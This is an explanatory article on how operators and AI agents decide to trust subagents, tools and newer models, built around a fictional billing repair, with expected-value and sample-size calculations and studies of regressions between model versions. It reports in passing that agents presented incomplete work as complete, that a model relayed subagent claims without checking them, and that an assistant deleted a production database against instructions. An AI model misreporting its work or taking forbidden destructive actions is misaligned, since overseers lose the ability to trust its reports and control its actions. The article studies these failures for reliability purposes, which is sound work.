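# How deployed AI agents should decide to trust subagents, tools and upgraded models

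## What an agent hands over when it delegates

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are harnesses for programming. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

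Agents delegate much of their work. Most often an agent calls a tool, which is a piece of software such as a database query, a web search or a payment function. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 44 tool calls per session in Copilot sessions sampled from one week of June 2026. An agent may also start a second agent and give it part of the job. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for what it does, faces a related choice whenever a developer releases a newer model to replace the one the agent runs on. Each time, someone must decide how far to rely on the delegate, meaning the tool, agent or model that receives the work.

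### One wrong invoice

In a fictional example, a firm sends monthly invoices for subscription services and uses an agent to maintain its billing software. A customer complains that the firm charged her $500 after she moved from a $200 plan to a $300 plan on the 16th of a 30-day month. Half a month of each plan comes to $250.

The agent that receives the complaint is an orchestrator, which means it splits the job into tasks, hands them out and combines the results. It first gives a database tool the customer's account number and gets back the lines of her invoice, which include two full monthly charges. A second query finds 212 other customers who changed plan mid-month and paid for both plans in full, so the fault is probably in the code and not in her account.

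For the repair, the orchestrator starts a subagent, an agent that carries out a task an orchestrator gives it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) explains how this works in Codex. The main agent sends the subagent a message describing the job. The subagent works on the same files as the main agent but keeps its own conversation. It reports back when it finishes, and the main agent may then send it more work. At the billing firm, the subagent edits one function and returns a work report, its own account of what it did and what it established. It reports that the old code ignored the date on which a customer changed plan, that the new code charges by the day, and that all the tests pass.

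The two remaining actions are to deploy the new code and refund $250. That same week, the developer of the model behind the system offers the firm a newer version. The orchestrator and the subagent both run on the old one.

In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% of respondents used a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used agents that overlap or coordinate. These figures probably understate how much agents delegate to one another, because someone who opens one Claude Code session will count one agent even if that session starts five more. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents file-review jobs with instructions that neither required nor forbade subagents. Claude Sonnet 5, now a generation old, delegated in 61 of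 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Four models with downloadable weights delegated in 45 to 74.

### Two questions inside "trust"

Suppose a manager at the firm asks whether she can trust the subagent with billing code. She may want to know whether it will do the task correctly and report truthfully on what it did, or she may want to know what the firm should allow it to do. "Trust" covers both questions, and people can easily answer one and act as though they had settled the other.

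Suppose the firm's programmers have reviewed the subagent's last 200 repairs and found 197 of them correct. That record gives the firm good reason to assign it the next fault. It does not by itself justify letting the subagent put its own code into service without review, because one bad repair that goes live on the first of the month could misprice every invoice the firm sends. It is even weaker grounds for letting the subagent call the refund function, since none of the 200 repairs involved a refund and the firm may not recover money sent to the wrong account.

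The answers can also differ the other way round, when a firm has almost no confidence in a delegate but still lets it do nearly anything inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. The delegate might be a cheap model that the firm has never tried and that may well be wrong half the time. If it gets a copy of the code and some fake customer records, the worst likely outcome is a wasted afternoon.

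Many developers already seem to treat permission as separate from accuracy. Sixty per cent of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey block agents from making unapproved system changes. Over the previous year, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%. The survey cannot establish why developers block these changes, but doubt about accuracy is unlikely to be the whole reason.

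The manager should also judge separately whether a subagent does correct work and whether it reports truthfully. If a subagent fails to find the billing fault and admits it, the firm has to try again. If it fails and reports success, it does much more harm, because the orchestrator may have little except the report to go on. Smyth and colleagues found that agents frequently presented incomplete reviews as complete. So besides the subagent's record of correct repairs, the manager needs to know how it reported the three that went wrong.

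*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with the task. It also includes "trust calibration", which means matching trust in a delegate to its true capabilities. Calibration helps answer the manager's first question but leaves much of the second open. The firm could know exactly how often its subagent is right and still have to decide whether to let it handle payments. Very little responsibility transfers in a case like this one. If the repair fails and the customer pays double again next month, she will complain to the firm, and the firm cannot refer her to a subagent.

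### Who decides, and what each can see

The operator makes its decisions before the job starts, and the orchestrator decides the rest while the job runs. In Genkit, a Google toolkit for building agents, the operator lists the available subagents, caps the number of delegations in one turn and sets how many recent messages the harness forwards to a subagent, according to the toolkit's documentation, *Multi-agent delegation*. Within those limits, the orchestrator chooses a subagent by its description. The documentation's example of a coding subagent has the description "Writes, debugs, and explains code. Use for programming tasks."

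The operator's description is thin evidence of what a subagent can do. If the operator overstates the subagent's abilities, the orchestrator has nothing to check the description against until the work comes back, and may not be able to tell even then. The operator can reduce this risk by testing the subagent first and describing it no more broadly than the tests support.

| | Operator | Orchestrator |
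|---|---|---|
| Decides | Which models, tools and subagents the system contains; what each may do | Whether to delegate a task, to which delegate and with what instructions; whether to accept the result |
| Can see | Tests and past jobs; suppliers' documentation; the full record of a job afterwards, if the harness keeps one | The complaint and the conversation so far; descriptions of the delegates; tool results and work reports; any files it shares with a subagent |
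| Cannot see | The particular job in advance; most steps as they happen; much of how the developer trained the model | The subagent's own conversation; the code inside a tool; a delegate's past results or the firm's policies, unless the operator supplies them |

The operator has better evidence than the orchestrator, but the orchestrator is present throughout the task and so is better placed to act in time. A person could in principle watch every step, but Liu and colleagues found that agents, not users, started 87% of the model calls in their data, and a firm that followed each one would save little by using an agent. The orchestrator's view is narrow, however, because a subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and returns only a summary to its parent (Rijo, 2026, *Subagent*). This keeps the orchestrator's own window uncluttered, but the summary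 leaves out the wrong turns, the skipped files and the test that the subagent ran twice before it passed.

Those steps are still recorded in the subagents' separate session records. Smyth and colleagues merged these records into the main transcript before they scored a run, and an operator can build its harness to do the same. Even without the merged records, an orchestrator that shares a workspace with its subagent can open the changed file and rerun the tests. At the billing firm, it could recalculate the disputed invoice and check whether the answer is $250. But it may not make these checks. Anthropic has acknowledged, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

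A subagent's failures return the same way its results do. In Genkit, the orchestrator receives a failure as tool output, and the person who asked for the work is not automatically told. The operator therefore has to write instructions for when the orchestrator should continue the task, try another specialist, or ask the user. If the billing firm forgets to write them, its subagent could give up on the fault without any of the staff finding out.

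The operator keeps control of a subagent's permissions, though the orchestrator's settings can affect them in ways that are easy to miss. In Claude Code, some permission modes on the main agent override the mode the operator wrote for a subagent, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How a tool, a subagent and a new model differ

A tool usually does one fixed thing. The firm's invoice query returns the same lines for the same account regardless of why the orchestrator asked for them, and a programmer can read and test the query. Tomašev and colleagues treat outsourcing at the level of a simple subroutine as a lesser case of delegation that still needs care but has a far more limited scope. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* applies the same distinction in its rule that deterministic file operations and commands should use a script instead of a model. At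 the billing firm, code should calculate part-month charges so that an agent doesn't have to work them out afresh for each customer.

A tool that runs commands in a terminal, however, will run almost any command the agent types, so its scope depends on the agent's judgement and any limits the operator has set. This was the second most common tool in Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, with 17% of calls. An operator who approves it has in effect approved a very large number of tools.

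A subagent has to interpret its task. If it is told to "fix the double charge", it could make the code prorate by day, which is what the firm wants. It could drop the charge for the old plan, so that the customer pays $300. Or it could write an exception for her account, which would bring her invoice to $250 but leave the other 212 customers overcharged. Each change removes the $500 invoice, and an honest report could describe any of them as a fix.

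An ordinary Claude Code subagent also starts without the orchestrator's conversation, so it has no information about the 212 unless the message includes it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* therefore says the message should give the exact question, the sources and actions the subagent may use, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and the point at which the subagent should stop and report uncertainty. These details leave the subagent less room for interpretation, but the firm would still want it to have some, because nobody could have written a script for this fault before it appeared.

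The number of interpretations depends on the system. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally start more subagents on harder tasks. At its busiest, Codex had one to three working at once on average, whereas Kimi Code created 67 per run on one group of tasks and had about 37 open at once. An orchestrator may also get better results by doing the work itself. Anthropic's *Building agents* recommends subagents for verification, parallel work and separate permissions, yet reports that in several business deployments a single agent frequently produced better results, often at lower cost. One reason it gives is that agents lose details when they pass context back and forth. A single agent might also do better on the billing repair, which changes one function.

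A new model differs from other delegates because it takes over every task at once, including the orchestrator's. Some systems mix models, but *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* used one model as both main agent and subagent by default, and Liu and colleagues found that simultaneous model calls within a single turn nearly always went to the same model. If the billing firm accepts the upgrade, the new model will write the repair as subagent, and as orchestrator it will write the instructions for that repair and decide whether to accept the result. A weakness in the model could therefore pass through every step.

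Switching models may change even how often a system delegates, with no change to its settings. Smyth and colleagues ran two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, in Claude Code, where one delegated in 61 runs and the other in 44. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, appears not to start subagents unless someone asks it to.

The old version made the 197 correct repairs, so they give the firm some reason to expect good work from the new version but don't show how well it performs. The firm also shouldn't leave the choice to its orchestrator, which sees one job at a time and would be deciding on its own replacement. Unlike the orchestrator, the operator can keep the old version running, if the supplier still offers it, and give both versions the same work.

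## How much evidence a task calls for

The billing firm's record of 197 correct repairs out of 200 is enough evidence to allow another draft repair, but not an unreviewed change to the live billing database. The firm needs a way to decide how much more evidence the live change requires.

### Task properties and the DeepMind proposal

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general framework that treats delegation as a sequence of decisions that settle authority, responsibility, accountability, roles, limits and how to establish trust. Of the eleven task characteristics they list, four matter most in deciding how much evidence a task calls for. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. For example, an agent can discard a draft email but cannot recall one it has sent. Verifiability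 is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Uncertainty is doubt about the inputs, the surroundings or the chance of success.

At the billing firm, a draft repair and a deployed repair could contain the same code, and they would then be equally uncertain and about equally easy to check. But deploying the repair is more critical and less reversible, because the firm can restore the old code in minutes but cannot unsend a month's invoices.

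The paper defines an agent's reputation as its public record and trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. On this view, the 197 repairs make up the subagent's reputation, and the firm still has to choose its thresholds.

An orchestrator can do more about a task's verifiability than about its other properties. Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test. "Fix the double charge" is too loose to check precisely. The orchestrator could instead ask for a test that expects $250 on the disputed invoice,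 then a code change that passes the test, then a recalculation of the other 212 customers' invoices on a copy of the database. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends the rule to evaluating whole agent platforms.

Splitting a job into parts has its own risks. If there are five parts and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all five succeed only about 95% of the time. Parts that pass their separate checks may also fail when combined, so the whole job still needs its own check.

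Formal delegation also has overhead, including negotiation, instructions, verification and the orchestrator's own computation. Tomašev and colleagues infer a "complexity floor" below which a delegator should skip the formal procedure, because the overhead could exceed the value of the task. Tasks below the floor are short, fairly certain and of little consequence, but the paper doesn't quantify it. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation to subagents, includes a workable version in its orchestrator instructions, which say to delegate a subtask only if it takes more than one reasoning step or more than one tool call in sequence, and its result can be verified independently. Under this rule, the orchestrator would not delegate the query that fetched the customer's invoice.

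*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) measured part of this overhead by giving ten small programming tasks to two older Claude models, either as ordinary requests or as explicit contracts that listed the permitted files, the required evidence and the acceptance criteria. Contracts raised token use by 13% and running time by 38%. All 64 runs passed their hidden tests, so contracts brought no gain in correctness. Model-based reviewers rated the evidence returned with the work at 4.73 out of 5 on average for contracts, against 3.90 for ordinary requests, and the gain was larger for the weaker model. Because no run failed, the experiment cannot show whether better evidence helps a reviewer catch failures, which is the main thing the billing firm would be paying for.

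The DeepMind paper itself is a proposal without experiments. Much of it concerns infrastructure for an open market of agents, such as competitive bidding and automated contracts with money held in escrow, for which a firm with one orchestrator has little use. In August 2026 Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, reduced it to four principles for Google Cloud's customers:

- Verify delegated work.
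- Match each task to the cheapest model that can do it reliably.
- Pass on only the data and permissions that the task requires.
- Beware the "zone of indifference", the range of requests that an agent carries out without questioning them.

Their post says the research proved that delegation involves intelligence. That is too strong, since nobody had tested whether agents that follow the framework delegate better than agents that don't. The post is more careful about verification, conceding that it may not always be possible to make a plan in which everything can be reliably graded. It suggests that human judgement is best used on the parts that can't be.

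### An expected-value rule

The framework identifies the considerations but does not give a formula for weighing them against one another. A simple expected-value calculation can do this. Let p be the chance that the delegate succeeds and B the gain if it does. If it fails, a check catches the failure with probability d, and the firm pays R to redo the work. With probability 1 − d the failure gets past the check, and the firm loses L. The check costs C either way. Delegation is worthwhile when

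pB − (1 − p)(dR + (1 − d)L) − C > 0

L reflects criticality and reversibility, d and C reflect verifiability, and p reflects uncertainty. The check's miss rate, 1 − d, is the share of bad results it lets through.

The money figures that follow are invented. Suppose a correct repair is worth $40 to the billing firm, redoing one costs $20, and a check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. If the check misses a faulty draft, the firm loses $200 of programmers' time. A failure then costs 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $200 = $56 on average. Delegating a draft breaks even when p, the subagent's chance of success, is (56 + 5)/(56 + 40), so the firm should delegate if p is above 63.5%. For a change to the live billing database, an uncaught failure might cost $20,000 in refunds and lost customers. The average cost of a failure rises to $4,016, and p has to be above 99.1%. If the subagent succeeded 98.5% of the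 time at both tasks, as it has with its repairs so far, the firm would earn about $34 on average from each draft and lose about $26 on each live change.

A better check can help more than a slightly better delegate. If d rises to 0.99, the threshold for the live change falls to 86.5%. Rearranging the rule shows why. The highest failure rate that the firm can accept is

(B − C) / (B + dR + (1 − d)L)

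When L is very large, (1 − d)L is much larger than the other terms in the denominator, so halving the miss rate nearly doubles the acceptable failure rate. Making the change easier to undo also raises the acceptable failure rate, because it reduces L. If a tested backup limited the loss to $500, the threshold would be 77.6% even with the ordinary check.

These figures assume that the better check costs no more than the old one, which is unlikely. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to check the result, with diminishing returns to effort. On an exponential curve, which they describe as common, catching 99% of errors takes nearly three times as much effort as catching 80%. If the firm's costs rose in proportion, the check would cost about $14 and the threshold would be 90%, still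 far below 99.1%. The firm may not be able to find a check that catches 99% of faulty billing changes, however.

Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in checking ability can change the best choice from full delegation to none. The billing firm is close to such a point. At a success rate of 98.5%, live changes lose money on average if the check catches 88% of failures but make money if it catches 89%. The firm is unlikely to know the catch rate that precisely, so a small expected profit is a poor reason to go ahead.

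The rule simplifies in other ways, some of which matter more than others:

- **Redone work.** The rule gives the firm no gain after a caught failure, whereas in Huang and colleagues' model a worker who redoes the task may still succeed. If the firm always collected its $40 after redoing the work, the threshold for a draft would fall to 45%. The threshold for the live change would stay at 99.1%.
- **False alarms.** A check may also block good work. If it blocked a tenth of correct repairs and the firm redid them all, that would add up to $2 per task.
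- **The alternative.** Zero stands for leaving the task undone. If the orchestrator could write the draft itself for a net gain of $30, the subagent would have to beat $30, and its threshold would rise to 94.8%.

The rule also gives one way to locate the complexity floor. If checking takes as much effort as the task is worth, no success rate is high enough to justify delegating it.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a related idea, the "delegation envelope". An agent may take an action on its own only if the probability that the action meets all its conditions reaches a threshold, which never falls as the action becomes more severe. The agent has to ask at the edge of the envelope, and escalate or abstain outside it. The definition does not set the threshold, but a firm can calculate one with the expected-value rule if it can assign a value to each outcome.

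### Turning a threshold into a number of trials

The firm cannot observe p directly and has to infer it from past work. Suppose a delegate succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tasks. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is p multiplied by itself n times. To have 95% confidence that the delegate is above the threshold, the firm needs a run so long that a delegate exactly at the threshold would complete it no more than 5% of the time. That gives

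n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the firm rounds n up. Quality engineers have long used this formula to choose sample sizes. Jose (2023) gives the example of 59 failure-free samples for 95% reliability at 95% confidence. The firm's invented figures produce these requirements:

| Task | Loss if a failure gets through | Share of failures the check catches | Success rate must exceed | Successes needed, with no failures |
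|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft code fix | $200 | 80% | 63.5% | 7 |
| Change to live billing database | $20,000 | 80% | 99.1% | 346 |
| The same change, better check | $20,000 | 99% | 86.5% | 21 |
| The same change, tested backup | $500 | 80% | 77.6% | 12 |

For success rates near 100%, dividing 3 by the acceptable failure rate gives almost the same answer. A short record without failures proves little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, calculates that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, and 50 with a failure rate of 5.8%.

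The chance that the delegate is good enough depends partly on what the firm had reason to believe beforehand, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that this chance is 95%. A firm that began by treating every success rate as equally likely, and cared only about the average outcome, would approve the live change after 114 successes. Asking for 346 adds a margin of caution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the margin from the stakes instead. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, a test that finds no harm has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials when the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when it is between 0.1% and 0.05%.

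However, the subagent has sometimes failed, and each failure increases the number of trials the firm needs. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), establishing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The billing firm's subagent failed three times in 200, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate is above about 96.2%. That is more than enough for drafts but below the 99.1% needed for live changes. A longer record at the same rate would not help, because the observed success rate of 98.5% is itself too low.

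All of this holds only if the past tasks resemble the new one. The 200 repairs were code changes that programmers reviewed, so they are weak evidence about edits to a live database. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result on test cases places no limit on the rate of harm in actual use, unless there is reason to think the test cases resemble actual use.

The trials also have to be independent. If one code change corrects 212 invoices, the firm has seen one success, not 212. Weaker dependence between trials also raises the number required. Kaur applies a standard correction under which trials in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as half that number of independent trials, so the firm would need roughly 660 trials instead of 346.

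Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. If the firm scored the trials with a check that catches 80% of failures, some apparent successes would be failures, and it would need 433 clean results instead of 346.

Finally, the delegate has to stay the same. A new model version, new instructions or different tools make a different system, so the count of trials starts again, although running the old and new versions on the same tasks can make each trial more informative. Even an unchanged agent varies from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents capable of solving a task often failed to do so consistently. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer releases have since overtaken. Repeating a task reveals this inconsistency, but five runs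 of one task don't replace runs of five different tasks.

### Guesses, rare disasters and prohibitions

A firm with no relevant record has to guess p, and the agent's own estimate may be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that code changes written by the same model were correct, on 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average when 35% were correct, Gemini 3 Pro 77% when 22% were, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% when 27% were. At its prices for a draft, the billing firm would expect to gain $9 per task if it relied on GPT-5.2 Codex's estimate, but would lose an average of $27 at the true success rate. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, which still left a large gap.

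Newer models have replaced all three, and self-assessment seems to be improving. Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence matched actual success rates noticeably better in recent models, although the models had not become consistently better at identifying which of their tasks had failed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to predict whether it would complete tasks in a simulated household, which cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a model could help an orchestrator decide what to delegate, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to accept the result.

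The loss L is usually a guess too, and the number of successes needed is very sensitive to it. If an uncaught failure in the live database would cost $100,000 rather than $20,000, the firm would need about 1,700 successes instead of 346.

Past losses can be a poor guide to L when most of the expected loss comes from rare events. Suppose 99 out of 100 uncaught failures cost $200 each and the other costs $2 million. The average is about $20,000, but a firm that had seen 50 uncaught failures would have a 60% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. It would probably set L at $200 and conclude that a success rate of 63.5% was enough. Even a firm that knows the odds can go wrong by using the average, because a single $2 million loss might close the business before later gains could make up for it.

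Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would hide. They instead treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Severe violations were rare in their simulated customer-service tasks, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model, which should worry a firm that wants an agent to handle bills.

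Tomašev and colleagues similarly want agents to obtain explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. They also propose "safety floors", mandatory checks on certain classes of task, including financial transactions, that nobody may skip to save time or money. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its release tests. An agent must pass every repetition of every test of its safety and authority rules, while a pass rate such as 95% may be enough for ordinary behaviour. Requiring a perfect score on the safety and authority tests is a sensible condition for release, but it cannot show that an agent will never break a rule, because five clean runs of one test are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

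The billing firm should therefore prohibit some actions outright instead of calculating p. If deleting the only copy of its payment records would cost $2 million, the rule would require about 34,000 consecutive successes before letting the subagent delete records based on an 80% check. The firm will never collect that many, and there is no good reason to give a subagent that ability. The prohibition will occasionally block a harmless deletion, which will take up a few minutes of a programmer's time.

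The firm should not rely on an instruction alone to enforce the prohibition. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a programming tools company, that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The firm can withhold the delete command from the agent and keep a second copy of the records where no agent can reach it.

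## Comparing a newer model with the old one on your own tasks

The billing firm can judge the newer model by giving it the same tasks as the old one and looking at where their results differ.

### Why a better average can hide new failures

In this invented example, the firm collects 500 past tasks with known correct results. The old model gets 420 right (84%) and the new one 440 (88%). Both scores are well below the 98.5% record on everyday repairs because the firm deliberately included many difficult tasks.

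The manager might assume that the new model gets the same 420 tasks right and 20 more. The results for individual tasks are less reassuring:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 395 | 25 |
| **Old model wrong** | 45 | 35 |

The new model fixes 45 tasks and breaks 25, for a net gain of 20. The two averages would be the same if it had fixed 20 tasks and broken none, or fixed 80 and broken 60.

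A task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct tasks that the new model gets wrong. Here that is 25 out of 420, or 6.0%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all tasks instead, which gives 25 out of 500, or 5.0%. Sheng and Lu's version is more useful to operators because they want to know how much of the work that now succeeds will start to fail.

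A new failure may also do more damage than an old one. After 200 repairs, the firm's programmers know which faults the old model handles badly, and they check those repairs more carefully. Negative flips occur on the kinds of repairs the old model got right, which the programmers have learned to trust.

### Negative flips before 2025

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image recognition and found that flips occur even without an upgrade. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting values, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on about 5% of the test images.

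Yan and colleagues then changed the training to penalize the new network for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. In one experiment, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, with almost the same accuracy.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 for a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Accuracy barely rose, from 72.7% with Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2, yet Llama 2 got 10.3% of the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right. Further training using both models' outputs reduced these negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The reductions were much smaller when the new model was far more accurate than the old one.

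An operator can use such methods only if it can train the model. Most firms instead use a supplier's model through an API and have to adapt to whatever the supplier releases. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested four prompts for labelling online comments as toxic or harmless on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, treating each pair of models as a possible upgrade. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and upgrade, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

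The best prompt also changed from one model to the next. In one upgrade, accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points with a simple instruction but rose about 4 points with a prompt containing two worked examples. An operator that tests the new model only with the old prompt could therefore reject a model that needed slightly different instructions.

The regressions were also unevenly distributed. In a set of discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing by "slices", or groups of similar cases, because single predictions change too often to serve as tests and the overall average is too coarse. The billing firm's slices might be part-month charges, refunds and database changes.

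Checking only the tasks where the model seems unsure can miss many negative flips. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of them were on inputs where repeated runs had given no sign of uncertainty. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals on newer open models and found that none was best for every kind of task or every upgrade, although some worked well enough that sending risky cases back to the old model may be useful.

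### Three GPT models, nine comparisons

The early studies mostly ran each model once per question. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked every question 50 times. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer releases have since overtaken. They compared each model with its successor, and also GPT-5.4 with Sol, since some customers skip a version.

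The researchers used 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026 they collected 135,000 responses, changing only the model name in the requests.

Fifty runs allow a reasonable estimate of a model's chance of success on each item. Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably improved or regressed only if that chance moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made luck an unlikely explanation. The test was Fisher's exact test, with a correction for testing many items at once. To check the method, they shuffled the old and new models' results for each item 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In each of the nine comparisons, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes at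 all. The real data produced many:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
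| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items regressed. A firm that looked only at the average would have accepted all six upgrades without knowing about those regressions. It would also have missed improvements on 6.7% to 10.7% of items in the three comparisons where the average fell.

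Whether a new model is an upgrade also depends on which model a firm is replacing. In mathematics, Sol was better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5. A supplier's announcement may compare the new model with a version that the billing firm never used.

The scoring method also matters. IFBench has a strict score and a loose score that ignores certain differences in surface format. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so Sol followed the instructions about as well as before but was less exact about the form of its answers. Whether that counts as a regression depends on whether people or software will read the answers. A person will not care if an amount arrives as "$250.00" when the instructions asked for "250", but an invoice program that expects a plain number may reject it. A firm should use the strict score for answers that software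 will read, and can use the loose score for those that people will read.

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes failed, because items that every model always passes cannot reveal a change. Their percentages are therefore probably higher than a firm would see on routine work. They also tested models on single questions, not as agents using tools. The study shows that averages hide regressions, but the billing firm cannot use it to estimate how many to expect.

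### What single runs miss

Fifty runs per task would be expensive for most firms, but one is too few. If both versions have an 80% chance of succeeding at a task, one run of each will produce a negative flip (the old version succeeds and the new one fails) 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even though the new version is no worse. If the chance of success instead falls from 90% to 50%, one run of each will produce a negative flip only 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5).

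*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), which Xu and Wu cite, measured this problem by asking small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, results changed reliably on 425 questions. A comparison of one run from each model, with both set to choose the most likely output at every step, missed the change on 179 of those questions, or 42%.

Single runs also raised false alarms. Of the 329 flips they flagged, 83 (25%) were on questions with no reliable change. The paper's abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but the counts give a share nearer 5%. An operator that investigated every flip would waste about a quarter of its effort, which is tolerable and a smaller problem than missing 42% of the real changes.

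The 42% comes from one upgrade between small models, but Xu and Wu's data suggest that larger models are no easier to test. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random for each model and item, the two runs showed no flip in 232 of the 457 reliable changes (51%) and a flip in the wrong direction in another 18.

A firm can reasonably start by running each task five times per model, though five runs can establish little about any single task. By Fisher's exact test, a fall from five successes to one is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), but a fall from five to two is not (p = 0.17). The firm can then run the tasks that look worse more times, and it should judge them on the new runs alone because it selected them for their poor first results.

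### Rules, memory and output formats

An upgrade can change more than a model's accuracy, and a model's assurances don't reliably predict whether it will still follow the operator's rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, reported 5,760 runs with three open models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace decision from one of 12 regulated fields and pushed back on its choice, for example by citing an urgent deadline or a manager's insistence, or by arguing that the rule did not apply.

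A separate model rated the stated commitment to the rules at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run. With the same background instructions and memory, 93.8% of GLM's decisions after the pushback were compliant, compared with 94.5% of DeepSeek's and 97.1% of Gemma's. Swapping GLM and Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 points, and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak, because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek could be due to chance.

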